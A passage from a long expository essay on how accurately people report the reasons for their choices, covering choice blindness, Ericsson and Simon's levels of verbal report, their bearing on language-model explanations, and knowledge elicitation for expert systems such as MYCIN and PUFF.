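Research on the observer comparison stalled in the 1980s. The psychologist Peter White thought he had evidence that people report more accurately when they can remember the events of the process. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no support for this. The same year, White concluded that Nisbett and Wilson's original proposal was "at present untestable" because nobody could establish how much introspection had gone into any given report.

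### Three patients with divided brains

In all these experiments, the evidence of error comes from comparing groups. The position of the stockings affected the passers-by as a group, but we can't tell which of them gave wrong reasons. To tell that, an experimenter has to know what caused a particular person's choice and know that the person doesn't.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In these patients, a picture flashed to the left of where they are looking reaches only the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand. The left half, which controls speech in most people, does not receive it.

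In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on one side and a snowy scene on the other, so that the left half of his brain received the claw and the right half received the snow. They asked him to point to related pictures, and he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had chosen the shovel because of the snow, but the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow.

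According to NEJM Clinician's summary, Gazzaniga hypothesized that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, "even for the wrong reasons". The evidence comes mostly from explanations given by three patients, known as P.S., J.W. and V.P. They show that a person can give a false reason fluently and without unease, despite lacking the relevant information. But all three patients had severe epilepsy and divided brains, so their explanations are a poor guide to how people with intact brains explain their choices.

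### The swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to observe healthy people giving wrong reasons for their choices. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

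Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographed faces. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across to the participant while his sleeve covered the original, so the participant ended up holding the face he or she had rejected.

The experimenters discarded two participants who saw through a clumsily performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps they picked out later from their pile of photographs, even doubtful cases, raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. Participants did not notice more swaps when the faces were less similar, but they noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

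Some of the explanations could not have been true. For instance, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman a few seconds earlier might say that he chose her for her dark hair. Johansson and colleagues counted an explanation of this kind only when all three independent raters agreed that it referred to a feature unique to the wrong face.

Other participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman they were shown wasn't smiling, so the original choice still influenced some explanations. Many of the remaining explanations could have applied to either face because they mentioned features both had, such as a nose.

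Participants may also have heard "why did you choose her?" as "what do you like about her?" and answered by looking at the photograph in front of them. Such an answer can accurately describe the face, and even what the participant likes about it, but still give the wrong reason for the choice.

Johansson and colleagues (2006) tested whether invented reasons sound different from real ones, which would help a listener be on guard against them. They used a new group of 80 people. After removing the swaps that participants had noticed and some bad recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 explanations of choices that the speaker had not made. One person, holding the photo of the face she had chosen, said "the eyes are radiating there, and the mouth too". Another, holding the photo of the face she had turned down, said "I like big eyes" and also praised the mouth.

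The researchers looked at hesitations, laughter, hedges such as "I suppose", word lengths, verb tenses, and words that other researchers had found to be more or less common in lies. In more than 30 comparisons, they found only two notable differences. When participants talked for up to a minute, nouns made up 8.9 per cent of their words about real choices and 7.8 per cent of their words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7 and 3.7 per cent respectively. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, and neither is statistically significant after the standard correction for making so many comparisons.

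The invented reasons seem to have sounded very much like the ordinary ones. The failure to find differences between them could mean that the tests were too weak, but the same word counts showed more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were able to detect some differences.

This does not show that people also invent the reasons for their ordinary choices. Someone who praises the eyes of the woman she really did choose may be remembering what drew her to that face, which is impossible after a swap. Johansson and colleagues said only that reports about some decisions may sometimes be confabulations. They would have preferred to find clear differences between the reports people gave with and without a swap, because these might have helped them tell confabulated reasons from real ones.

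In a commentary on the 2006 paper, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that the choice was trivial and the situation highly artificial. When participants saw a photograph they hadn't chosen, they may have found it easier to give a new reason than to accept that their action had gone wrong. Some may have noticed the swap but been too polite to mention it.

Politeness cannot explain much of the result. Of the participants in 2005 who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted a swap if there had been one, which would be a strange thing to say if they were hiding that they had seen it. To address the objection that the experiment was artificial, Johansson and colleagues studied supermarket shoppers, who tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked one. The shoppers were then secretly given the other to sample while they explained their preference. They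 noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and fewer than half even when the jams were cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit.

The complaint about triviality is harder to answer, because hardly anyone cares which of two strangers or two jams they prefer. Moore and Haggard suggested trying moral decisions instead, and Johansson and colleagues agreed that their shopping study did not meet that challenge.

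### When people get their reasons right

Nisbett and Wilson's general claim has not held up well. Wilson conceded in 2002 that it went too far, and the objections about process leave it unclear what would count as evidence for or against it. The experiments with swapped photographs support a narrower claim, that a person can give a sincere and specific reason for a choice and be wrong, yet sound no different from someone who is right. This claim does not depend on how a process is defined.

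Nisbett and Wilson noted an exception in 1977. When clinical psychologists and stockbrokers say how much weight they give to each piece of information, their figures usually bear at least some relation to the weights that researchers calculate from their decisions. But these people had studied formal rules for making such decisions, and could perhaps have given the same weights before seeing any patients or stocks. Nisbett and Wilson recommended asking them for the weights beforehand, or asking what weights a colleague would use, and crediting introspection only if their reports on their own decisions were more accurate than those answers.

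Kellogg (1982) found a more direct exception in experiments on learning new concepts, reported in *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?* People's reports were inaccurate when they had learned automatically, by unconsciously registering how often things occurred, but accurate when the task led them to deliberately test one hypothesis after another. That may be why Subject 3 could explain clearly that R was odd, while shoppers had no idea that the position of the stockings mattered. Ericsson and Simon had already made a similar distinction in their 1980 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, based on whether a person had attended to the information.

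## Ericsson and Simon's account of which reports can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists needed a theory of how people produce verbal reports, just as anyone who weighs things needs at least a rough idea of how a balance works. Without one, psychologists had been inconsistent. In experiments on learning a rule, they treated a subject's "yes" or "no" to each picture as hard data, but if the same subject said he was trying out "small yellow circle" as the rule, they were inclined to dismiss the remark as introspection.

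Ericsson and Simon treated a person's remark as one more piece of behaviour for the theory to explain, as in protocol analysis. They did not assume that it had "any privileged status as a direct observation", or even that it matched what went on inside the person.

Suppose a researcher asks someone who has just solved a problem whether they used subgoals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because the person could say it without recalling how they solved the problem. If they immediately name particular subgoals, and these fit the other evidence of how they solved it, the answer is harder to explain unless they remember using them. An unprompted remark such as "I was first trying to get X" is stronger evidence still, because the researcher has not revealed any interest in subgoals. Psychologists already apply this principle to solutions. They ask people for the answer to a puzzle instead of asking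 them to raise a hand when they have solved it, because people could hardly give the answer without having found it.

### From attention to speech

In Ericsson and Simon's account, when people attend to something they see, hear or recall, it enters short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items at a time, perhaps four. They called what people attend to heeded information. People can report it directly if it is already in words, but otherwise they first have to find words for it. New items soon push out the old ones, though some heeded information also reaches long-term memory, and people may be able to retrieve it later.

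Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head will at various moments hold in mind the 7, a carried 3, the intermediate result 315 and finally 765, and they can report any of these. Someone who adds 3 and 4 holds in mind only those two numbers and then 7. The answer comes straight from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report.

Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalization by how much a person has to do between heeding something and saying it:

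- **Level 1** is saying what is already in words, as when the person multiplying says "three hundred and fifteen".
- **Level 2** is putting a thought into words without otherwise adding to it. Someone sliding numbered tiles around a frame may see where a tile should go and have to turn this into "move 7 up".
- **Level 3** requires further thinking. A driver told to call out every traffic hazard has to keep checking whether the things they notice count as hazards. Someone told to give a reason for each move in a puzzle may have to come up with one.

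Concurrent reports at the first two levels should be sound because speakers need only express what is already in mind and have little time to forget it. Level 1 reports should not slow them down, though Level 2 reports may. At Level 3, the request gives people something new to think about, so it can change how they do the task. Their answer may also describe a thought they didn't have until someone asked.

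Retrospective reports can be nearly as good as concurrent ones if the task was short and people are asked about it immediately, since some of the information they attended to will still be in short-term memory. After dozens of similar trials, however, people tend to confuse one trial with another.

Asking "How did you do these tasks?" at the end of a long session is riskier. People might recall a procedure they knowingly followed, or generalise from the two or three trials they remember. They might also redo a task in their heads and describe that, or say how people should do such tasks. The researcher can't easily tell which of these a person has done. Ericsson and Simon preferred the approach of wartime interviewers who asked pilots to recall one time in combat when they had felt badly disoriented, and describe what they had seen, heard or felt.

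Pressing people for an answer can make their reports less accurate. In one experiment, a boy played a wheel of fortune on which different pictures signalled a win or a loss. He could predict the outcomes correctly, but when the experimenters asked how the pictures differed, he accurately said he didn't know. They kept asking until he described a difference, and his description did not fit the pictures.

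Ericsson and Simon thought this accounted for most of Nisbett and Wilson's results, since the experimenters had often asked about causes that people had never heeded, sometimes long after the event. They also pointed out that everyone in Maier's two-cord experiment who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, a detail others had neglected.

This reply concedes that people often can't say what caused their choices. Ericsson and Simon also admitted that the experiments contained little evidence of what the subjects had attended to, so their explanation is partly after the fact. The theory would be circular if the only sign that someone had attended to something was that they could report it correctly. To avoid this, researchers need another way to predict which reports will be accurate, such as analysing what the task requires or how practised the person is.

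### Checking reports against behaviour

Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed a conflict between concurrent reports and behaviour. In it, subjects sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, subjects put 71.8 per cent of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule only 48.4 per cent of the time, so they seemed to know more than they could report.

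Dulany and O'Connell, who repeated the experiment in 1963, had a simpler explanation. With two piles, someone who guesses will be right half the time. If subjects knew where 43.6 per cent of the cards went and guessed the other 56.4 per cent, they would get half of the guesses right and place 71.8 per cent of the cards correctly (43.6 plus 28.2). So they knew the answer about as often as they stated the rule. Dulany and O'Connell also checked individual trials and found that subjects had put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408.

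That consistency is impressive, but the test is fairly easy, since someone who has just announced a rule may follow it because they announced it. People did what they said, but we can't tell from this result whether they would have done the same if they had kept quiet.

### Does talking change the thinking?

Researchers test whether thinking aloud changes how people think by comparing people who do it with people who work silently. The early results favoured Ericsson and Simon. In a 1973 experiment, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to tell pictures of letters apart solved as many problems as 20 who worked silently, but took about 50 per cent longer, as expected at Level 2. Newell and Simon's logic students explored much the same correct and mistaken paths as 64 Yale students who worked silently, though only seven students thought aloud.

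Asking people for reasons did change their performance. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, players move a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Players who had to give a reason for every move did much better on a harder version afterwards. This effect is useful for a teacher, but a psychologist who asked for reasons to learn how people normally solve the puzzle would have changed how they solved it.

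Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, ran a stricter test. They had 24 students do four tasks, each under a different reporting condition. By Ericsson and Simon's criteria, talking should have been harmless in two of the tasks, five-letter anagrams and choices between gambles. It might have interfered with adding three three-digit numbers, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory, and with Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns.

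| Task | Expected effect on accuracy | Change in accuracy when talking | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | None | Not significant | +44% |
| Gambles | None | +20 percentage points | +22% |
| Addition | Possible harm | −14 percentage points | +7% |
| Raven's matrices | Possible change | Not significant | +7% |

The addition result fitted the theory, but the gambles result did not. Students had to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff, for example between a 32 per cent chance of $6.90 and a 54 per cent chance of $4.30. The averages are $2.21 and $2.32, so the second is slightly better, but working this out takes tedious multiplication. Russo and colleagues suggested that people took shortcuts when working silently and made more effort when an experimenter could hear them. They called this speculation, and only six students did each task under each condition. Still,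 they reasonably advised researchers to include a silent group every time and not to rely on the theory.

They also collected retrospective reports straight after each problem. While adding, students mentioned an average of 3.6 low-level steps. Afterwards, students who could see only their answer mentioned 0.6, apparently because they had forgotten most of the steps. But students who could see the original problem mentioned 5.2, more than students mentioned while adding. Some were probably inferring their steps from the numbers in front of them, much as people who held the wrong photograph could find reasons in the face they were looking at.

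The broadest evidence is a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best. According to Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, it found that thinking aloud alone did not affect performance, while requests for explanations and other extra information improved it. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this, though Ericsson was testing his own theory. An average effect near zero can also occur when opposite effects cancel out, as they did across the four tasks Russo and colleagues used, where overall accuracy did not change. Double and Birney describe another experiment in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by the equivalent of 11 IQ points but did not improve younger adults' scores.

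### Problems that need a sudden insight

In one puzzle, a man and his son are in a car accident. The father dies, and at the hospital the doctor looks at the boy and says, "This child is my son!" People who get stuck may go over the facts repeatedly until it suddenly occurs to them that the doctor is the boy's mother. They can't report the steps that led to this idea because they aren't aware of any.

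Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, suspected that talking would make such ideas less likely to occur. They gave students insight problems and ordinary problems that could be solved step by step, and had some of the students talk as they worked, following standard think-aloud instructions. In one experiment, the success rate on insight problems was 35 percentage points lower for the students who talked than for the silent students, but the two groups did almost equally well on the ordinary problems. The ordinary problems were at least as hard, so the effort of talking can't easily explain the difference. Schooler and colleagues proposed that talking keeps people's attention on what they can put into words, which interferes with searching memory for the missing idea. They called such effects verbal overshadowing.

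Ericsson (2002) replied that overshadowing studies tell people what to put into words, whereas proper thinking aloud lets them express their thoughts freely. That is a good answer to experiments in which people had to describe a face before trying to recognise it, but not to this experiment, in which Schooler and colleagues asked people to say whatever crossed their minds.

Later results conflict. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (*Verbalization and problem solving*, 2010) compared 40 people who thought aloud with 40 who worked silently, and found that talking impaired performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones. This suggests that the difficulty of describing shapes may explain some of the effect. But Kiyokawa and Dienes (*A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*) reanalysed earlier data and concluded that some researchers had been wrong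 to report no overshadowing.

The largest effects come from *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025). Talking cut the share of people who solved an insight problem from 57 to 13 per cent, and raised the share who solved a letter-arithmetic puzzle (simpler than DONALD + GERALD) from 30 to 80 per cent. However, the talkers also had to explain their procedure, which makes their reports closer to Level 3, and the experiment included only one problem of each kind. The results are poor evidence against plain thinking aloud, but they suggest how much a request to explain can alter performance.

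All these comparisons test whether talking changes performance, not whether the reports are true. Two groups could solve equally many anagrams even if the people who talked left out half their thoughts. Russo and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to test the truth of a concurrent report without a second record of the thinking, made at the same time. For people, the best available records are things like eye movements and puzzle moves, which show much less detail than speech.

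### Practice leaves less to report

Even an honest and undisturbed speaker will have little to say about a skill they have practised for years. Ericsson and Simon compared practice to compiling a computer program, which means translating it in advance into instructions that the machine can run directly. The program then runs perhaps ten times faster, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected. Likewise, a practised person no longer holds the intermediate steps in short-term memory, so a beginner may be able to report steps that an expert can't.

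This can happen within a single experiment. People who learned pairs of items often said they had used a third item to link the two, but they reported fewer links after ten extra rounds of practice. Asking experts to explain more fully may also change how they do the task. When clinical psychologists had to talk through their judgments and answer questions about them, they took two or three times as long and seem to have weighed the information about each patient differently.

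Silence in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote in 1945 that a protocol is relatively reliable "only for what it positively contains".

### How far the levels apply to language models

A chain of thought looks most like Level 1, since it is already in words. Comșa and Shanahan liken it to the inner monologue people describe when reflecting on their feelings and beliefs. An explanation a user requests afterwards is usually Level 3, because the user is asking for a reason. If the model wrote a chain of thought first, it can draw on that text, but the explanation is then no more reliable than the text.

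A general self-description, such as "I avoid giving risky medical advice", is also a Level 3 report, and an especially doubtful one. Ericsson and Simon put general questions, such as how one hits a golf ball, in a separate category because people can answer them without recalling any particular occasion. A model can likewise describe itself in general terms without drawing on anything it did in a particular conversation.

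The distinction between reporting information and explaining a process also applies to verbal accounts of language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws this distinction and points out that the information in an account can be accurate even when the explanation built on it is not.

Ericsson and Simon trusted Level 1 reports partly because saying a thought aloud should not change the thinking. A chain of thought, however, feeds back into the model's computation, and developers use it because it improves the answers. Comparing answers given with and without a chain of thought would therefore often show a difference, as developers intend. Even so, if a model multiplying 17 by 45 writes down the partial product 315, that doesn't prove that its next step used the number.

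A deeper problem is that a language model may have no equivalent of short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon expected people to be able to report their slow, deliberate thinking because its intermediate results pass through a small store whose contents people can put into words. A language model's layers can use activations from a great many earlier tokens at once, and developers don't set aside a few of them for the model to report. Some internal states do seem to be reportable, since *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models can detect concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations. But "heeded information" has no settled meaning for a language model, so researchers can't use Ericsson and Simon's theory to predict which states a model can report.

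## Interviewing experts to build expert systems

According to Ericsson and Simon, the people with the most practice at a task may be the least able to describe how they do it. From the mid-1960s, AI researchers came to depend on such people. Someone writing a program to solve puzzles could act as their own expert, but most programmers didn't know how to identify a molecule or choose an antibiotic, so they had to ask someone who did and store the answers as rules in an expert system. Researchers came to call this questioning knowledge elicitation, and the person who did it a knowledge engineer.

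Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford began DENDRAL, one of the first expert systems, in 1965. It worked out a molecule's structure from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and measures the pieces' masses. DENDRAL's rules described how particular structures tend to break, so the program could discard candidates that did not fit the readings. For one compound, the rules about mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million possible structures, but when the researchers added readings from a second kind of instrument and a simple theory for interpreting them, only the right structure remained.

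Feigenbaum (1977) concluded in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from general methods of reasoning. This was nearly the reverse of the hope behind the General Problem Solver. He called knowledge acquisition "the bottleneck problem" because existing reasoning methods were largely good enough, and programs were limited by how fast engineers could get knowledge into them.

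Programming was part of the difficulty. The earliest version of DENDRAL had the atomic weight of carbon written into a function, so adding a new element meant rewriting the function. The remedy was to store facts separately from the code that used them. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the builders of the medical program MYCIN, this separation made adding knowledge easier, but by less than they had hoped.

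The rest of the difficulty lay with the expert. Feigenbaum thought that much of an expert's knowledge stays private because the expert is unable, rather than unwilling, to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." That same year, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people tell more than they can know. Feigenbaum still thought a second person could uncover the private knowledge through painstaking analysis if the expert was working on many specific problems.

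### From a doctor's statement to a rule

MYCIN began as Edward Shortliffe's doctoral thesis at Stanford. It advised doctors on treating blood infections and, later, meningitis. It stored its knowledge as if-then rules, like those Newell and Simon wrote for Subject 3, but Feigenbaum said his group's rules bore "only a historical relationship" to theirs. He wanted each rule to contain a piece of knowledge that a specialist would find meaningful by itself.

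*Knowledge Engineering* prints a 1974 session in which a user enters a new rule into MYCIN. The user typed that if an organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood, and probably entered the body through the gut, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*. When prompted to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10, the user entered 9. The program then printed the rule as it had stored it, with "gram negative rod" split into one condition for how the organism stains and one for its shape, and prompted the user to approve it.

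Writing down a rule took less time than testing and revising it. The expert told the engineer what to add or change, and the engineer edited the rules and reran some old cases to see whether the change had broken anything. If it had, they discussed the problem and tried again. Otherwise the expert tried the program on new cases until it made a mistake, and they went back to the rules to correct it. They stopped when the program had handled a substantial number of new cases without trouble.

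This procedure gave experts something specific to disagree with. A doctor who cannot say how she reaches a diagnosis may still recognise a wrong one. MYCIN could show the rules it had used, which helped doctors find the faulty step. Their objections might then reveal conditions for a rule that they had never mentioned.

Newell and Simon had tested their rules against a particular person's remarks, but MYCIN's builders checked whether the advice was right. A rule that led to the right drug would have passed even if no doctor had ever reasoned that way.

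The certainty figures show how far a rule could be from anything the doctor had in mind. The builders had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts wanted to see similar rules first, largely because they found it hard to choose a number. They could judge that one piece of evidence was stronger than a second and weaker than a third, and place the new rule between them. So a "9" was probably what Ericsson and Simon call a Level 3 report, something the doctor worked out because the program required a number, rather than a strength the doctor had been using all along.

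Another Stanford program, PUFF, diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. The engineers worked through 100 carefully chosen cases with one lung specialist and derived 55 rules. According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook then recorded these rules. A person can agree to each rule separately without noticing what the rules imply together, and the specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps and inconsistencies that emerged, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules.

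The engineers then tried PUFF on 150 cases that they had not used to write the rules. Its diagnoses agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the disease and on whether a diagnosis that was off by one degree of severity counted as a match. Subject 3's analysts had not run this kind of test on new problems. But the test compared only the conclusions, so it could not show that the specialist reached them by the same 55 rules.

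PUFF took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time, but the expert's time could be a greater bottleneck for larger systems. The expert-system builders Richard Duda and John Gaschnig wrote in 1981 that a model with a few hundred rules might take several months of the expert's time and even more of the builder's. That estimate is not far from PUFF's rate of nearly an hour per rule. At that rate, 300 rules would take about seven weeks of full-time work, and few specialists can give up their other duties for that long, so the work would usually be spread over a longer period.

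Some practitioners thought researchers exaggerated the problem. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff drew on the experience of a company that built such systems. He proposed that elicitation could be relatively simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. This seems sensible. Lung-function tests produce a short list of measurements, so the expertise to interpret them was presumably among the easier kinds to elicit.

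### Why experts left things out

Much of expertise lies in what a person notices. Robert Hoffman, an experimental psychologist, studied people who interpret aerial photographs for the US Army's mapping laboratories. *Methodological preliminaries to the development of an expert system* (Hoffman, 1984) describes an expert who looked at one photograph and said which bacterial infections people sent to the area were likely to catch. The expert had inferred this from the climate and the pattern of ponds and vegetation. A beginner could have seen the same ponds without making the inference. Hoffman says that experts may use this kind of knowledge without being aware of it, and so learn what they know as someone draws it out. The same expert might never have thought of bacteria if asked in general how to read an aerial photograph.

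The form of the questions made this worse. The program ran on rules, so the engineer tended to ask for rules, whether or not the expert's knowledge came in that form. Bloomfield, in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, describes the interview as a kind of role-play, in which experts reflect on their work in an abstract and artificial way and may say what they think the engineer wants to hear. They can usually state some formal rules and known facts, but Bloomfield argues that what they leave out can matter more, because it provides the context in which they apply the rules.

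The engineer's initial ignorance of the expert's subject was also a problem. *Knowledge Engineering* points out that the words experts use to explain their subject to a novice are probably inadequate for solving difficult problems in it.

Critics including Hubert Dreyfus made a more radical objection, which Bloomfield takes seriously. They held that experts work from whole situations they remember, not from rules. If so, an interview produces rules that the expert learned in training or made up to answer the question, rather than an incomplete list of the rules the expert uses. Engineers often asked experts whether a rule looked right, but Bloomfield notes that an expert may find a rule reasonable and never use it.

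Experts may be tempted to answer from their training because somebody has already put it into words, as van Someren and colleagues warned about architects. Hoffman's work gives some idea of how much a textbook can differ from an expert's own opinion. He combined the published guides to interpreting aerial photographs, known as keys, into one list of 1,427 entries. An expert interpreter then read every entry aloud and corrected it, which took about ten hours.

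The expert changed or deleted 431 entries, or 30 per cent, and added 209 new ones. Hoffman drew the moral "Don't trust the published keys." For example, the guides gave no distinctive gully shape for alluvial fans, the deposits that spread out where streams leave mountains, but the expert said their gullies are usually U-shaped.

That accepts the interpreter's view rather quickly. Experts wrote the guides too, and Hoffman says that many of the corrections came from differences between their experience and this interpreter's. People's reports conflicted, as they did in the dispute over imageless thought, but here anyone can check the claims about gullies by looking at alluvial fans. The corrections do show that an expert who repeats the textbook may be making many statements that he would reject if he considered them one at a time.

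### Comparing ways of asking

By the 1980s engineers had several alternatives to the interview, and researchers began to compare them. Hoffman counted how many useful statements each method produced per minute. Going through the list of published entries produced about 1.2 new statements a minute, counting additions, changes and deletions.

Hoffman also tried withholding information. Two experts looked at pairs of overlapping photographs for one minute, without maps or any other background. He then took the photographs away and asked each expert to say everything they could about the area. After ten minutes, the experts looked at the photographs again and talked for another five. One expert made 1.9 statements a minute that involved an inference, such as an estimate of yearly rainfall, and the other made 2.9. Both were reluctant to speculate until he encouraged them.

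The photograph task, which withheld information, seems to have produced about twice as much as the interview, but Hoffman counted the results differently. He counted only statements that altered the list in the interview, but every inference in the photograph task, including any already in the guides.

The experts also differed more than the methods did. Both saw the photographs of the Scottish Highlands and the Hudson Valley, and across those two sessions one made 31 inferences and the other made 89. The interview used only one expert and the photograph task only two, so nobody could tell how much of the difference in yield came from the method.

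Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 1990, which they reported in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*. They tried four techniques in two fields where the task was to classify things, with eight experts in each field:

- a structured interview
- protocol analysis of experts thinking aloud
- card sorting, in which the expert sorts cards that name items from the field into piles and says what distinguishes the piles
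- a laddered grid, in which the engineer asks what is above and below each concept until they have built a hierarchy

Protocol analysis was the least efficient method, which is not surprising, since practised people have little to report and transcripts take a long time to code. The choice of fields may also have favoured card sorting, in which people classify things directly. An efficient method can still give a false picture of how people work, because someone sorting cards may produce many tidy distinctions that they don't use.

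The researchers also put people who knew nothing about the field through the same kind of elicitation, a useful check that other comparisons lacked. These people produced plausible knowledge bases too. Nisbett and Bellows had got much the same result from the observers who never saw the job applicant's file. An engineer who gets a page of sensible rules from an interview therefore can't conclude that they came from the expert's experience, because common sense and some familiarity with how people talk about the subject might have been enough to produce them. To find out, the engineer would have to test the rules on cases that common sense gets wrong.

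*Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, which used a different mix of tasks, did not find thinking aloud to be generally worse. It compared thinking aloud with interviews, repertory grids (in which the expert rates examples on scales with opposite ends) and induction (in which a program works out rules from examples), using 24 subjects. The methods did not differ significantly in the knowledge they produced about diagnosis or interpretation. For debugging, interviews and induction did better than thinking aloud and repertory grids. Induction and repertory grids were quicker than interviews and thinking aloud. With 24 people and four methods, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests that the best method depends on the task and on whether the engineer is short of time.

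None of these figures measures the share of an expert's knowledge that stays hidden. To calculate it, a researcher would need a complete list of what the expert knows. Such a list would make the interview unnecessary, so any estimate has to use a substitute for it.

Hoffman's list shows how much it matters what we substitute for full knowledge of a subject. After the interpreter's deletions and additions, the list had 1,490 entries, 209 of them new. If those entries are treated as the full knowledge of the subject, the published guides had omitted 14 per cent of it. If a second expert had added another 200 entries, that share would have risen to about a quarter with no change to the guides.

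Pooling the statements of several experts has the same drawback. Each expert's share of the pool shrinks as more people join, and the pool never includes knowledge that none of them can put into words. Some of what an expert "omits" may also be something that only a colleague does. A percentage for expert omission therefore means little without a description of the list used to calculate it.

### MYCIN's advice against the specialists'

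*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested whether a finished program could still give good advice about meningitis with so much left out. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program.

A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a junior hospital doctor) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The tenth prescription was the one the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if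 it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
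| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that it was better. But the evaluation is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists on these cases, and much better than the student. MYCIN also did not get its results by prescribing every drug that might help. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every infection, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

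Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small number. They had picked varied and difficult ones, so the result may not hold for typical patients. MYCIN also worked from summaries written by people, so the test did not include examining a patient or deciding which observations to record. In medicine, some of the unstated skill that Hoffman found in his photograph interpreters would go into those tasks.

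The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, four prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. So even the best specialist could not have scored anywhere near 100 per cent, and there was no single body of expert knowledge for measuring how much MYCIN's rules had missed.

The rules also drew on sources other than doctors' accounts of their own practice. Yu and colleagues describe a knowledge base drawn from specialists' clinical experience, supplemented by published case series and hundreds of records from three hospitals, so the rules' success can be credited only partly to the interviews.

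Some of MYCIN's strength came from ways it differed from a doctor. Doctors have a saying that you have to think of a disease to recognise it. Once somebody had added a rare disease to MYCIN, it stayed in the program, and MYCIN checked the risk factors for each type of meningitis systematically. In one test case, a week of headaches and other symptoms before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculosis. Several of the human prescribers missed the tuberculosis and chose drugs that could not have treated it, or no drugs.

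A rule linking a week of headaches to tuberculosis is a claim about patients, so patient records can confirm or refute it. The doctor who supplies the rule may also believe that she uses it, but MYCIN's evaluation did not test that belief. Likewise, a doctor can check that a language model's reason for recommending a drug is pharmacologically sound without learning whether that reason influenced the recommendation.

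## Soybean diagnosis: rules experts stated against rules learned from cases

MYCIN's judges compared its advice with doctors' prescriptions, so they could not tell whether rules from another source would have worked better. Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, studied that question using soybean diseases. *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared diagnostic rules that experts had stated with rules that a program had learned from plants with known diagnoses.

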